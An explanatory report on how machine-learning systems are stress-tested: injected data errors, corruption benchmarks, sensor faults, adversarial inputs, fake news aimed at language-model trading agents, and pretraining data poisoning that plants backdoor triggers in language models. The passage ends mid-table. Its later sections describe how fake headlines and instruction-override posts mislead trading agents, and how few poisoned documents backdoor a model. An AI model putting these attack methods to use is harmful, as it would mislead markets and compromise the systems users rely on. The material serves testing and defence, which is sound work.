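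Drift alarms, which compare the distribution of recent data with that of earlier data, do not show why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity falls, subscribers may be losing interest, or a failed database join may be filling in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever. The alarm looks the same in both cases, and its size is a poor guide to how much the model's performance has dropped.

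The company also can't measure the damage directly, because it won't know for some time who has left. It has to estimate the model's current F1, and the estimate depends on what the company thinks went wrong. A method that assumes the subscribers have changed was off by 0.01 on average when they had, and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 for the failed join and by 0.41 for the change in behaviour. Leest and colleagues propose what amounts to a shock test based on a fault that has just occurred, in which engineers track what has changed in the data pipeline, reproduce the change on older records whose outcomes are known, and see how it affects the model.

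The 60 defaults entered as repaid could get past all these checks. No field is blank and "repaid" is a valid entry. The recorded default rate falls from 16% to 10%, which might set off a drift alarm if earlier batches were correct, but there is no drift to detect if the bank has always recorded these loans wrongly.

### Injecting errors on purpose

Error injection adds known errors to data to see what they do, whereas a check looks for errors that are already there. JENGA (2021) damages only the data that a trained model receives, not its training data. CleanML (2021) compared how different methods of cleaning already dirty datasets affected the models trained on them. REIN (2023) injects typing errors, open and disguised missing values, swapped cells and random noise. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) used REIN to damage 10%, 20%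 and 30% of the cells in ten datasets. Shades-of-Null (2024) tests methods for filling in missing values, using gaps that follow hand-written patterns.

Newer tools give testers finer control. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) presents a web demonstration built on tab-err, a software library that lets testers set the type of error, its rate and its mechanism separately. The type might be a number multiplied by ten because someone used the wrong unit, or an "h" typed as a "j". The mechanism extends Rubin's scheme from missing values to every kind of error, so a tester can compare typing errors injected at random with the same errors injected at the same rate only where another column has a certain value. The team's automatic cleaner found about 65% of the errors whichever mechanism they used. But cleaning improved the performance of the model trained on the data by only 0.7% when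 the errors were random, compared with 3.5% when they depended on another column and 2.9% when they depended on the damaged column itself. Presumably the random errors had done less harm.

*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) explores a different route to realism, which is to have language models generate the errors.

Tests that inject errors without looking for the worst place to put them often find little damage. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, damaged up to 80% of the values in the training data for 14 kinds of model, with 30 runs for each combination of model, error and column. Maurino counted a change in F1 as meaningful if it averaged more than 5% of the clean score. On records of visits to an online shop, only 44 of 728 combinations changed F1 by that much, and in 40 of those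 the errors raised it. On a set of credit records, 77 of 980 combinations passed the threshold, and again most of the changes were improvements.

In one case, adding outliers to a minor column raised a simple linear classifier's F1 to an average of 87% above its clean score, although F1 collapsed once more than 60% of the values were damaged. Maurino suggests that outliers may make the rarer class easier to pick out. Another possible reason is that all the models ran on default settings, so some may have been badly tuned from the start. Adding errors is unlikely to be a good way to fix poor tuning, but the result shows that a dose-response curve does not always slope down.

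Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, report similar resilience in TabPFN, a model that is trained once on millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without retraining. Its AUC stayed high when they mislabelled up to 35% of the examples. But they chose those examples at random and used an artificial table in which two columns carried all the useful information. The result is therefore weak reassurance for a bank like the invented one, whose errors fall on self-employed defaulters.

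### Searching for the worst pattern

Zhu and colleagues built SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) to find the pattern of errors that does the most harm. It uses a method attackers use to search for errors that could occur by accident.

A tester describes an error to SAVAGE in two parts. The **dependency graph** shows what the error depends on. For the bank's lost outcomes, arrows run from employment status, from the true outcome and from a random number N to the recorded outcome. An arrow means only that one value affects the chance of an error in another, and says nothing about whether self-employment causes default. The **corruption pattern** then states which records are at risk and what happens to them:

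If the borrower is self-employed and defaulted, and N ≤ 0.75, the recorded outcome is blank. Otherwise it is the true outcome.

Since N is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this rule blanks the outcome in about 60 of the bank's 80 self-employed defaults. To simulate wrong labels instead of lost outcomes, the tester has the rule record the opposite of the true outcome. To simulate selection bias, the tester has it delete the record.

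SAVAGE looks for the process M that solves

M† = arg min E[Ψ(A(M(D_train)), D_test)], over all M in the feasible set

M(D_train) is the training data after the damage. A is the whole pipeline, including training and any automatic cleaning, and Ψ is a score such as AUC on the clean test data D_test. E is the average over the random draws, so M† is the process with the lowest expected score. The feasible set contains the processes that the tester considers plausible. The tester might cap the share of damaged records at 10% or exclude combinations that the bank's software makes impossible.

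There are too many patterns to try them all, so SAVAGE searches at two levels. The upper level uses beam search to select the pattern's columns. It starts with single columns, keeps the few that do the most harm, extends each with every other column in turn, and repeats until the damage stops growing or the pattern reaches a maximum length. For example, if employment is the most harmful single column, the next round tests employment with age, employment with gender, and so on.

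For each set of columns, the lower level searches for the most harmful settings, such as the age range and the probability of an error. It starts with a few random settings and retrains the model on each. It then estimates two probability densities, one for the settings that did a lot of damage and one for the rest, and next tries the setting with the highest ratio of the first to the second. It updates both estimates after each result. This form of Bayesian optimisation needs only the final score, so it works on pipelines whose inner workings the tester can't see. In practice, SAVAGE skips the averaging and scores each setting on a single run.

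Zhu and colleagues also take some shortcuts. SAVAGE handles one type of error in one column at a time, and its patterns for missing values always involve the damaged column and the true label. For slow cleaning systems, it finds the columns with a faster method and then adjusts only the numbers. On 30,000 mortgage records, SAVAGE took about 24 minutes in all with the slowest system, instead of more than three hours without that shortcut.

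### How much damage the search finds

One experiment used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The pipeline automatically cleaned the damaged data and then trained a logistic regression, a simple standard model. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tried random gaps and two data poisoning attacks, which use the model's mathematics to calculate how to alter the records. The table gives the AUC.

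| Share of records damaged | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps, worst of 100 tries | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Back-Gradient attack | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Gradient Cancelling attack | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Random gaps did no more harm at 50% than at 10%. With SAVAGE's pattern, 10% was enough to bring the model close to guessing, and at 30% it ranked people worse than chance. The comparison with poisoning attacks somewhat overstates SAVAGE's advantage, because poisoning attacks are mostly designed for images and similar data, and these ones choose the records to alter at random. By 50%, the three differ little.

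SAVAGE also scores each candidate pattern on the same test data it uses to report results, so some of the damage may be specific to those records. That share doesn't seem large, because patterns found on 1% of a set of 3.2 million mortgage applications did about as much harm on the full set.

Even after cleaning, AUC fell by more than 0.05 with most of the methods tested when less than 10% of the values in a single column were missing. Filling gaps with the median worked worse than filling them with the mean, although statisticians usually consider the median safer. For example, if a yes/no column has 55 ones and 45 zeros and 11 of the ones go missing, the median drops to 0 and all 11 gaps get the wrong value, while the mean only falls from 0.55 to 0.49. Label errors and selection bias did more harm than missing values. On the census data, either one brought every method below an AUC of 0.6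 once it affected 15% of the records.

The comparison with Shades-of-Null's hand-written patterns is more informative than the one with random gaps, because those patterns were meant to be realistic. The comparison uses records of 905 people in India, from which a model predicts type 2 diabetes. On clean data the model's F1 score was 0.95. SAVAGE found that the most harmful gaps were in the records of people who had diabetes, no family history of it, and no more than two pregnancies.

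| Share of records damaged | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|
| F1, hand-written pattern | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| F1, SAVAGE's pattern | 0.81 | 0.36 |

If a clinic required an F1 of at least 0.85, its model would pass at both levels with the hand-written pattern but fail at both with SAVAGE's pattern. A tester could also run a reverse stress test by raising the share of damaged records in small steps until the model fails.

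Some models predict a range instead of a single value, and the search damaged these predictions too. Conformal prediction sets such ranges so that they contain the true value at a rate the user chooses. The rate actually achieved is called the coverage. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of conformal prediction on 442 patients, predicting how severe each patient's diabetes would become. One, CP-MDA-Nested, was designed to handle missing values.

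| Method | Target coverage | Clean data | With gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CP | 95% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| CP-MDA-Nested | 95% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Split CP | 80% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| CP-MDA-Nested | 80% | 81.6% | 73.5% |

The gaps affected about a fifth of the training records. At a target of 95%, they raised the share of patients outside CP-MDA-Nested's range from 5% to 11%. Its guarantee holds only if the gaps do not depend on the outcome once the other columns are taken into account, and SAVAGE looks for gaps that do. The sample is small and the results varied by several points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. (Zhu and colleagues also used SAVAGE to attack methods for making models fairer.)

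### Would such errors ever happen?

A program that searches for the worst case may find one that never occurs. Zhu and colleagues answer that the tester sets the limits of what is plausible, so "adversarial" in their sense does not mean rare or extreme. Each pattern is also a short list of conditions in plain terms, so someone who knows the data can reject an unrealistic pattern and run the search again without it.

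One of their experiments shows how unusual the worst patterns are. For missing values in a set of employee records, they tuned each of the 5,619 possible dependency graphs to do as much harm as possible. Of these, 4,885 (87%) lowered AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. This helps explain why random and hand-written errors so often look harmless. But the 16 aren't necessarily rare in practice, because real faults aren't spread randomly across the graphs, and one badly designed form could produce the same harmful pattern every day.

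Reading the diabetes pattern helps a tester judge whether it could occur in practice. The pattern blanks values only for patients who have the disease but seem to be at low risk, such as those with no family history. A clinic may well order fewer tests for low-risk patients, but that would leave gaps in the records of healthy ones too. To produce this pattern, something would have to remove the data after the diagnosis, perhaps a specialist clinic that takes over the patient's file. Staff can find out whether that happens. If it doesn't, they have a good reason to exclude the pattern, and an F1 of 0.36 should not count against the model.

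The reply is weaker when the person reviewing the patterns wants the model to pass. A developer can always dismiss the most damaging patterns as implausible, much as Barr expects banks to contest the assumptions that cost them capital. Requiring a written reason for each exclusion, and reporting the score with and without the excluded pattern, would make this bias harder to hide.

Real records can give some evidence of which error patterns occur, though less for the most harmful kind, in which errors depend on the values in the damaged column. MechDetect trains three models to predict where a column's errors fall. The first uses the whole table, the second does the same but with the error positions shuffled, and the third leaves out the column itself. If the first does no better than the second, the errors look random. If the first does better than both of the others, the errors seem to depend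 on the values in the column. On 101 datasets with known errors, Jung and colleagues identified the pattern correctly about 89% of the time. When Chandler and colleagues repeated the test with other types of error, accuracy was above 92% for random errors and for those that depended on another column, but only 71 to 73% for those that depended on the damaged column itself.

Those figures also depend on the tester knowing the true values. When Jung and colleagues gave the method only the damaged tables, it almost never recognised random gaps as random, because the blanks showed where the gaps were. A bank that wants to know whether missing outcomes depend on default therefore has to trace some of the borrowers whose outcomes are missing and find out whether they repaid.

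## How is a trained system tested against false and anomalous signals?

Testers can alter a finished model's inputs without retraining it, then compare its errors on the original and altered records. They normally keep the same correct answer for both. This is right if a sensor has failed, but if a patient really is getting worse, the correct answer changes along with the reading. A model that receives only the reading may be unable to tell these situations apart, which complicates tests of both faulty sensors and fake news.

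### Grading the damage

A range check easily catches some faults, such as a bedside sensor reporting an impossible oxygen level of 140%. Other faults produce values that look normal, such as a sensor frozen at 97%, a camera slightly out of focus or a price feed running ten minutes late. A reading can also be true but outside the range of the training data, as when electricity demand in a heatwave passes every earlier record.

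The usual way of grading such faults comes from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by using software to damage the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The 15 types of damage include several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as fog and frost, and digital damage such as heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

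Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference model, the 2012 classifier AlexNet:

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet), summed over severities s = 1 to 5

E_s,c(f) is the share of photographs that classifier f gets wrong under damage c at severity s. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors (CE). ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

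Much of that lead comes from ResNet-50's greater accuracy on intact photographs, where its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Suppose fog raises a reference model's error from 44% to 80%, averaged over the five levels, and a newer model's from 24% to 60%. The newer model's CE is 60/80, or 75%, even though fog raises both models' error by 36 points. The relative CE divides the increases instead of the totals, which gives 100%. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. A buyer who wants the fewest errors in fog needs the CE, while an engineer who wants to know whether a new design handles fog any better needs the relative CE.

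Severity levels assume that damage which looks worse to people is also harder for the model. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that this often fails for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They tested 11 models in 133 damaged settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, severe darkening cost nine of the models 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur cost them 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded types of damage at their highest level. (Some of that drop may be the test's fault, because a question about which object is higher has a different answer once the picture is upside down.)

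The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from changes to a picture's resolution or geometry. An ordinary resizing step in a company's own software might therefore do more harm than bad weather. All the models were open and had at most 30 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

Saxena and colleagues also ran each model without pictures, and the results show that a model can appear robust to damaged pictures because it hardly uses them. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% on MMBench with pictures and 40.0% without them. Its worst drop from damaged pictures was 33.9 points, which removed 70% of what the pictures had contributed. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder reasoning questions, its worst drop was only 5.6 points, but pictures had added just 7.4 points, so the share lost was about the same.

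### Forecasts from faulty sensors

For models that forecast from streams of readings, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, define eight faults. Readings may drift, shrink towards a flat line, become noisy or spike. Their timing may be stretched or compressed. A sensor may also freeze at its last value, or all the data may go missing for a while. For each fault p, the score is the ratio of the model's mean squared error with the fault to its error without it:

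D_p(f) = MSE_p(f) / MSE_clean(f)

Windmann and colleagues average this over a range of severities for each of the eight faults and report the worst average, so a model can't make up for a bad result on one fault with good results on the others. They tested the models on data from Beijing air pollution, a wind turbine's output, an electricity transformer and Californian road traffic.

Chronos-2, a large forecasting model that needs no training on the new data, did poorly. For pollution and wind power, it forecast clean data no more accurately than a rule that repeats the last reading. On the other two tasks, its worst-fault ratio was the highest of any model.

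Windmann and colleagues also trained models on seven other kinds of fault and tested those models on the original eight. This training consistently helped on road traffic. On pollution and wind power, it helped for some random seeds and hurt for others, so a supplier who trains against known faults can't count on protection from new ones.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher benchmark. It tested 21 forecasting models and placed each fault in the part of the history that mattered most to the forecast. It used four kinds of fault: a spike with distorted timing, a broken link between series that normally move together, a false change of trend with gaps around it, and a sensor error that spreads into other readings. The table gives the mean squared error of five models, averaged over all four kinds.

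| Forecasting model | Clean data | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.24 | 129.5 |
| LSTM, an older neural network | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 21.6 |
| iTransformer | 0.53 | 83.2 |
| TimesFM, a large pretrained model | 0.52 | 162.7 |

Across the 21 models, those that ranked better on clean data tended to rank worse for robustness (a correlation of −0.54). This is partly because the robustness ranking uses the increase in error relative to clean error, so the same increase counts for more when the clean error is small. But TimesFM also had one of the largest absolute increases. For every model, the typical increase in error from spikes and broken links was at most 18%. All 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold came from false trends and spreading errors.

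The LSTM's stability probably comes from passing its inputs through functions with a fixed maximum, which limits how far an extreme reading can move its forecast. Many newer models rescale each stretch of history around its own average and then shift the forecast back to that level. This helps when the level has really changed, but it also carries a false shift into the forecast. Windmann and colleagues found that adding one such method, RevIN, lowered error on clean data for two of their four datasets but raised the worst-fault ratio on all four.

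TS-Fault also scores every forecast against the future that followed the undamaged history. If the altered readings show demand climbing to a new level, a model scores worse when its forecast follows them. In a real power grid emergency, demand might climb the same way, and the LSTM's limited response to such readings could become a fault. The benchmark therefore measures how easily false readings mislead a model, and a tester needs a matching set of real changes to check whether the model still responds to them.

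How much the error grows depends heavily on the tester's choices. The error of a forecast that repeats the last reading was 32% higher under Windmann and colleagues' worst fault for the wind turbine, but about a hundred times higher in TS-Fault. The datasets differ, but most of the gap presumably comes from TS-Fault's much larger disturbances.

### The worst input within a limit

ImageNet-C measures average performance under damage that nobody aimed at the model, whereas an attacker looks for the single most harmful change. For an input x with correct answer y, the worst adversarial example is x + δ, where δ solves

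max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As before, ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, can be at most ε. For images, ‖δ‖ is often the largest change to any one pixel, with ε small enough that people notice no difference.

A hypothetical model forecasts whether a company's share price will rise, using yesterday's percentage change in that price (x₁) and in a competitor's price (x₂). It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and forecasts a rise if the score is above zero. With x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, the score is 0.2, so the model forecasts a rise.

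Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most 0.1. The most harmful change lowers x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. This lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The score becomes 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the model forecasts a fall. If a fault instead moved each number up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the four combinations would reverse the forecast.

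This advantage over random errors grows with the number of inputs. If 10,000 pixels all have weights of size w, the attacker's changes add up to 10,000εw, while random changes mostly cancel out and typically total about 100εw. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how raising or lowering each input would affect the loss. The "fast gradient sign method" takes one step in the most harmful direction. Stronger attacks take repeated smaller steps and pull the input back if it exceeds the limit.

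*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) attacks N-HiTS, a neural network trained on the share prices of S&P 500 companies. The network uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20, with an average error of 3.48%. The attack alters the price history in repeated steps to make the forecast slope upwards or downwards, since a trader cares more about the trend than the exact price. It doubled the forecast's slope, and a detector built to separate real price histories from altered ones was right only 57% of the time.

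The attack needs full knowledge of the model and the ability to change the prices it receives, which Luszczynski proposes to gain with malware. An intruder with that much access could presumably change the forecast itself, so the result is better evidence about the model than about the danger to a trading firm.

### Attackers who can only trade or post

Most attackers can't edit a model's inputs directly. In the two-number example, both inputs are market prices, so an attacker who wants to lower x₁ has to sell shares. That costs money, and other traders may push the price back up by buying them. Someone with only a social media account can't set either price but can write almost anything in a new post. A fraudster controls only their own transactions. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a 2026 survey, notes that attacks on transaction records may need to alter only a few entries, while attacks on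 price series spread small changes over many time steps. A realistic severity scale would measure attacks in dollars for the trader, posts for the social media user and transactions for the fraudster.

*The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone might attack forecasting models by trading. The attacker first trains a substitute model on public data and works out which share prices are cheap to move. The attacker then searches for small changes to those prices alone that would make the substitute model predict a crash, and trades until the real prices match. If investment firms' models make the same prediction, the firms sell, prices fall and the forecast comes true. The attack would be hard to recognise afterwards because the forecast would have been correct.

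No experiment supports this argument, which rests mainly on earlier findings that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another trained on similar data. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated trades could disrupt the plan halfway through, and reply that the attacker can adjust it or try again. But every attempt costs money, and firms may use private data that makes their models differ from the substitute. A tester could use the idea for a reverse stress test by running it in a simulated market to find the smallest sum that reverses the forecast.

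A false post moved the US stock market on 23 April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* that the S&P 500 index fell from about 1,578 at 1:07 pm to 1,563 by 1:10 pm, a loss of just under 1%, or $136bn, then recovered within three minutes. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12 pm.

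The false report never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so a trader who checked the tweet against the wire had a reason to wait. Newsday reported that some traders blamed automatic trading, but their remarks don't establish how much of the selling came from programs that had read the tweet.

That attack needed a trusted account, but *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an ordinary user could fool a stock predictor by quoting a real tweet with one word changed. In one example, changing "filled" to "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP switched the forecast from up to down. The tests used 10,824 cases covering 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016, and targeted only forecasts that the models had got right. The table shows how often one extra tweet reversed the forecast.

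| Model | Word changed at random | Word chosen by the better of two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding another, but Twitter users can't edit each other's posts, so a tester who allowed replacement would have exaggerated the danger.

In a simulation over about two years, an investor who followed Stocknet lost about a quarter of a $10,000 portfolio without any attack, and the attack increased the loss by $3,200. Few people would trade on a model with that record, and IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* says the three models were academic and probably not used directly in trading. Dakuo Wang, a member of the team, says in the article that an attacker doesn't need access to the investor's model. The experiment doesn't quite show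 that, because it used the gradients of the model under attack to search for the best word.

### Language models that trade on the news

Some investors now let language models trade for them. Robinhood, a US broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how such agents respond to invented news, using 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. Their attacker could post text but knew nothing about the agent.

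Invented news changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for posts that tried to override its instructions. Two posts of about 30 words changed its decision on every stock. When Wang and Saxena removed a cue such as a named source or the word "BREAKING", the success rate fell from 100% to zero, though the claim was the same. The agent was evidently responding to signs of credibility that anyone can add to a post.

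Most of these trials used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, but newer models also fell for fake news. Invented facts fooled GPT-4o 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the same two researchers tested one small model from each of that year's OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google families. All three sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2bn in 16 minutes in 2000.

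Other studies report smaller effects. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that invented items from a system called AutoRedTrader changed the trade 26.7% of the time. In another study in the survey, attackers altered one day's headlines with hidden text and look-alike letters, and annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 at worst. Software can strip out hidden text and convert the letters back, but this cleaning does not remove plausible false claims written in plain English.

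The 62% figure also includes any change in the action or the number of shares, whether or not an attacker could profit from it. More importantly, an agent that sells on news of a chief executive's arrest is right to sell if the news is true. An agent that ignores all news would get a perfect score on a test that contains only fake news.

These tests usually leave out the market's reaction. *TradeTrap* (2025) gives agents fake news while keeping prices unchanged, which isolates the effect of the text. After the 2013 tweet, the price fell too, so an agent that checked the tweet against the price would have found them consistent.

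To include that reaction, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market of agents that trade as the three models did. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run because the agents all sold their entire holdings at almost the same moment. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. The result depends on hundreds of agents reading the same feed and reacting alike. Real investors use different models and settings, so 400 real accounts would probably do less damage, but if many investors used one popular agent with its standard configuration, conditions could be close to those in the simulation.

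### What a system should do with a doubtful signal

One response is to train the model on adversarial examples so that it becomes harder to fool, but this usually makes it less accurate on normal inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when the trade is worth making. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the hardened model gives up. If every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the hardened one, and all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

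z = A × p

If an undefended model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to break even. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even accuracy is about 86.3% by the same reasoning. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do better to change the system around the model, so a shock test should examine that system too.

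The system might respond by not acting. In the simulated market, the crash disappeared when Wang and Saxena added automatic halts and strict loss limits that worked without input from the language model. A test of this response should record how often the system stops on normal data as well as on false signals, because an attacker may only want to shut it down. In a hospital, stopping is safe only if somebody notices, so an error message is better than a missing risk score that looks the same on the screen as a low one.

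Checking one source against another would have helped in 2013. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none both traces where a report came from and looks for confirmation elsewhere. The sources must also be independent. Wang and Saxena found that invented news still changed 74% of decisions when several agents read the same feed and debated it. Having one agent combine the others' reports cut this to 9%, but that is an improvement only if the system still acts on true reports. An attacker who knows about the check can also post the same lie from several accounts.

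Even a good check for false headlines blocks many true ones. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 important headlines, ten of them false, and its check blocks 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It blocks nine false headlines and about 50 true ones. Testers therefore need to include true headlines, preferably sudden and surprising ones, and measure the harm caused by delaying them.

The last option is to fall back on a simpler rule. One such rule, repeating the last reading, matched or beat Chronos-2 on clean pollution and wind power data, but its error grew a hundredfold in TS-Fault because the last reading was often false. A hospital's backup score would fail in the same way if it used the frozen oxygen sensor. The backup needs a different source of information, such as a nurse with a second sensor. The test should cut off or corrupt the main source completely to see whether the backup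 still works.

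## How is a system tested against deliberately poisoned training data?

Developers test for this by adding harmless poisoned examples of their own to the training data and checking what the model learns from them. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so the effect can last long after the attack, whereas a false headline misleads a finished model only while the model is processing it.

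### What the attacker wants and can reach

Suppose someone wants to poison the records of the invented bank, whose model learns from 1,000 past loans. A rival might want to make all the model's decisions worse. A fraudster might want it to approve just one application. A criminal gang might want a backdoor, so that the model approves anyone who names a certain employer and treats all other applicants normally. Only the rival's attack is likely to show up in the bank's ordinary performance figures.

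An attacker's options also depend on access. A broker who sends applications to the bank can add records but can't alter other people's, while an employee may be able to change the outcome of any loan. Outsiders have an easier route into language models through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection taken mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples, many written by contractors. The attacker's budget is the number of records or documents they can add or change.

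The attack is an optimisation problem with two levels:

Outer level: choose P, with at most k records, to maximise G(θ_P)

Inner level: θ_P = arg min_θ Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y), summed over all records (x, y) in D and P

The inner level is ordinary training. D is the clean data, P is the poison, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer looks for the parameters with the lowest total error on all the records, without knowing that some are poison. At the outer level, the attacker anticipates this training when choosing P. G measures the attacker's success. For the rival, G is the model's average error on clean cases. For the fraudster, it is the score the model gives one application. For the gang, it is the share of applications with the trigger that the model approves, minus a penalty for any change in the model's other decisions.

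Both levels are easy to solve if the model only learns a default rate for each group. Of the bank's 200 self-employed borrowers, 80 (40%) defaulted. A broker can bring that rate down to 25% by inventing 120 self-employed borrowers who repaid, because 80/320 is 25%. Inventing salaried borrowers would not change the rate for the self-employed.

Neural networks allow no such shortcut, so an exact search would have to retrain the model for every candidate P. (SAVAGE's search for the worst accidental errors has the same problem.) Researchers who test language models therefore tend to skip the outer search. They write one or two kinds of poison and vary the amount, so a cleverer attacker using the same amount of poison might do more harm than they measure.

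### Planting a harmless poison

The planted behaviour should be easy to measure and unlikely to appear by accident, such as answering in German after a nonsense trigger phrase. The developer writes examples that teach this behaviour, scatters them through a copy of the training data, and trains a separate model for each amount of poison, including none. The developer then gives each model prompts with the trigger, the same prompts without it, and prompts with a similar phrase. If only the exact phrase produces German, ordinary users are unlikely to come across the backdoor.

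The developer also measures the system's performance on ordinary tasks. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) likewise records each model's performance on its original task with and without the poison, the amount of poison, and whether anyone tested if the poison's effect survives further training.

The clean model used for comparison needs the same amount of training as the poisoned one. Otherwise, a tester could blame the poisoned data for a loss caused by the extra training itself. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave a language model extra training on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and its accuracy on a broad exam of 14,042 questions fell by 4.39 percentage points. A matched model trained on the true capitals lost nearly as much, so most of the loss came from the extra training. The remaining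 difference of 0.31 points could easily be chance (p = 0.266).

For general damage, the tester can draw a dose-response curve. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, did this for language models, with a share ε of the training tokens corrupted. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token is about as hard as picking one of 20 equally likely options. Compared with a matched clean model, perplexity rose by a fraction Δ that roughly followed a power law:

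Δ ≈ C ε^a

Halder and colleagues proved that under standard smoothness assumptions the exponent a should normally be 2. A small dose of poison, ε, shifts the parameters in proportion to ε. Training has already brought the error on clean data to its minimum, where the curve is flat, so the error rises only with the square of that shift. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In their experiments, however, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and during training. A developer therefore can't test a large dose on a small model and use a simple formula to predict what a small dose would do to a large model.

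### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on backdoors in pretraining usually fixed the poison as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents for a larger model, which suggests that large models are harder to attack. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment, which was the largest of its kind at the time.

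The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each read about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

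The harmless backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a made-up trigger word and normal text otherwise. The team could measure this during pretraining, without first teaching the model to answer questions. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

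One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor any model. With 250 or 500, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Charts published by Anthropic show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the larger models were no harder to poison.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's training data they make up, and how many documents an attacker would need to match the smallest model's share.

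| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12bn | 0.0035% | 250 |
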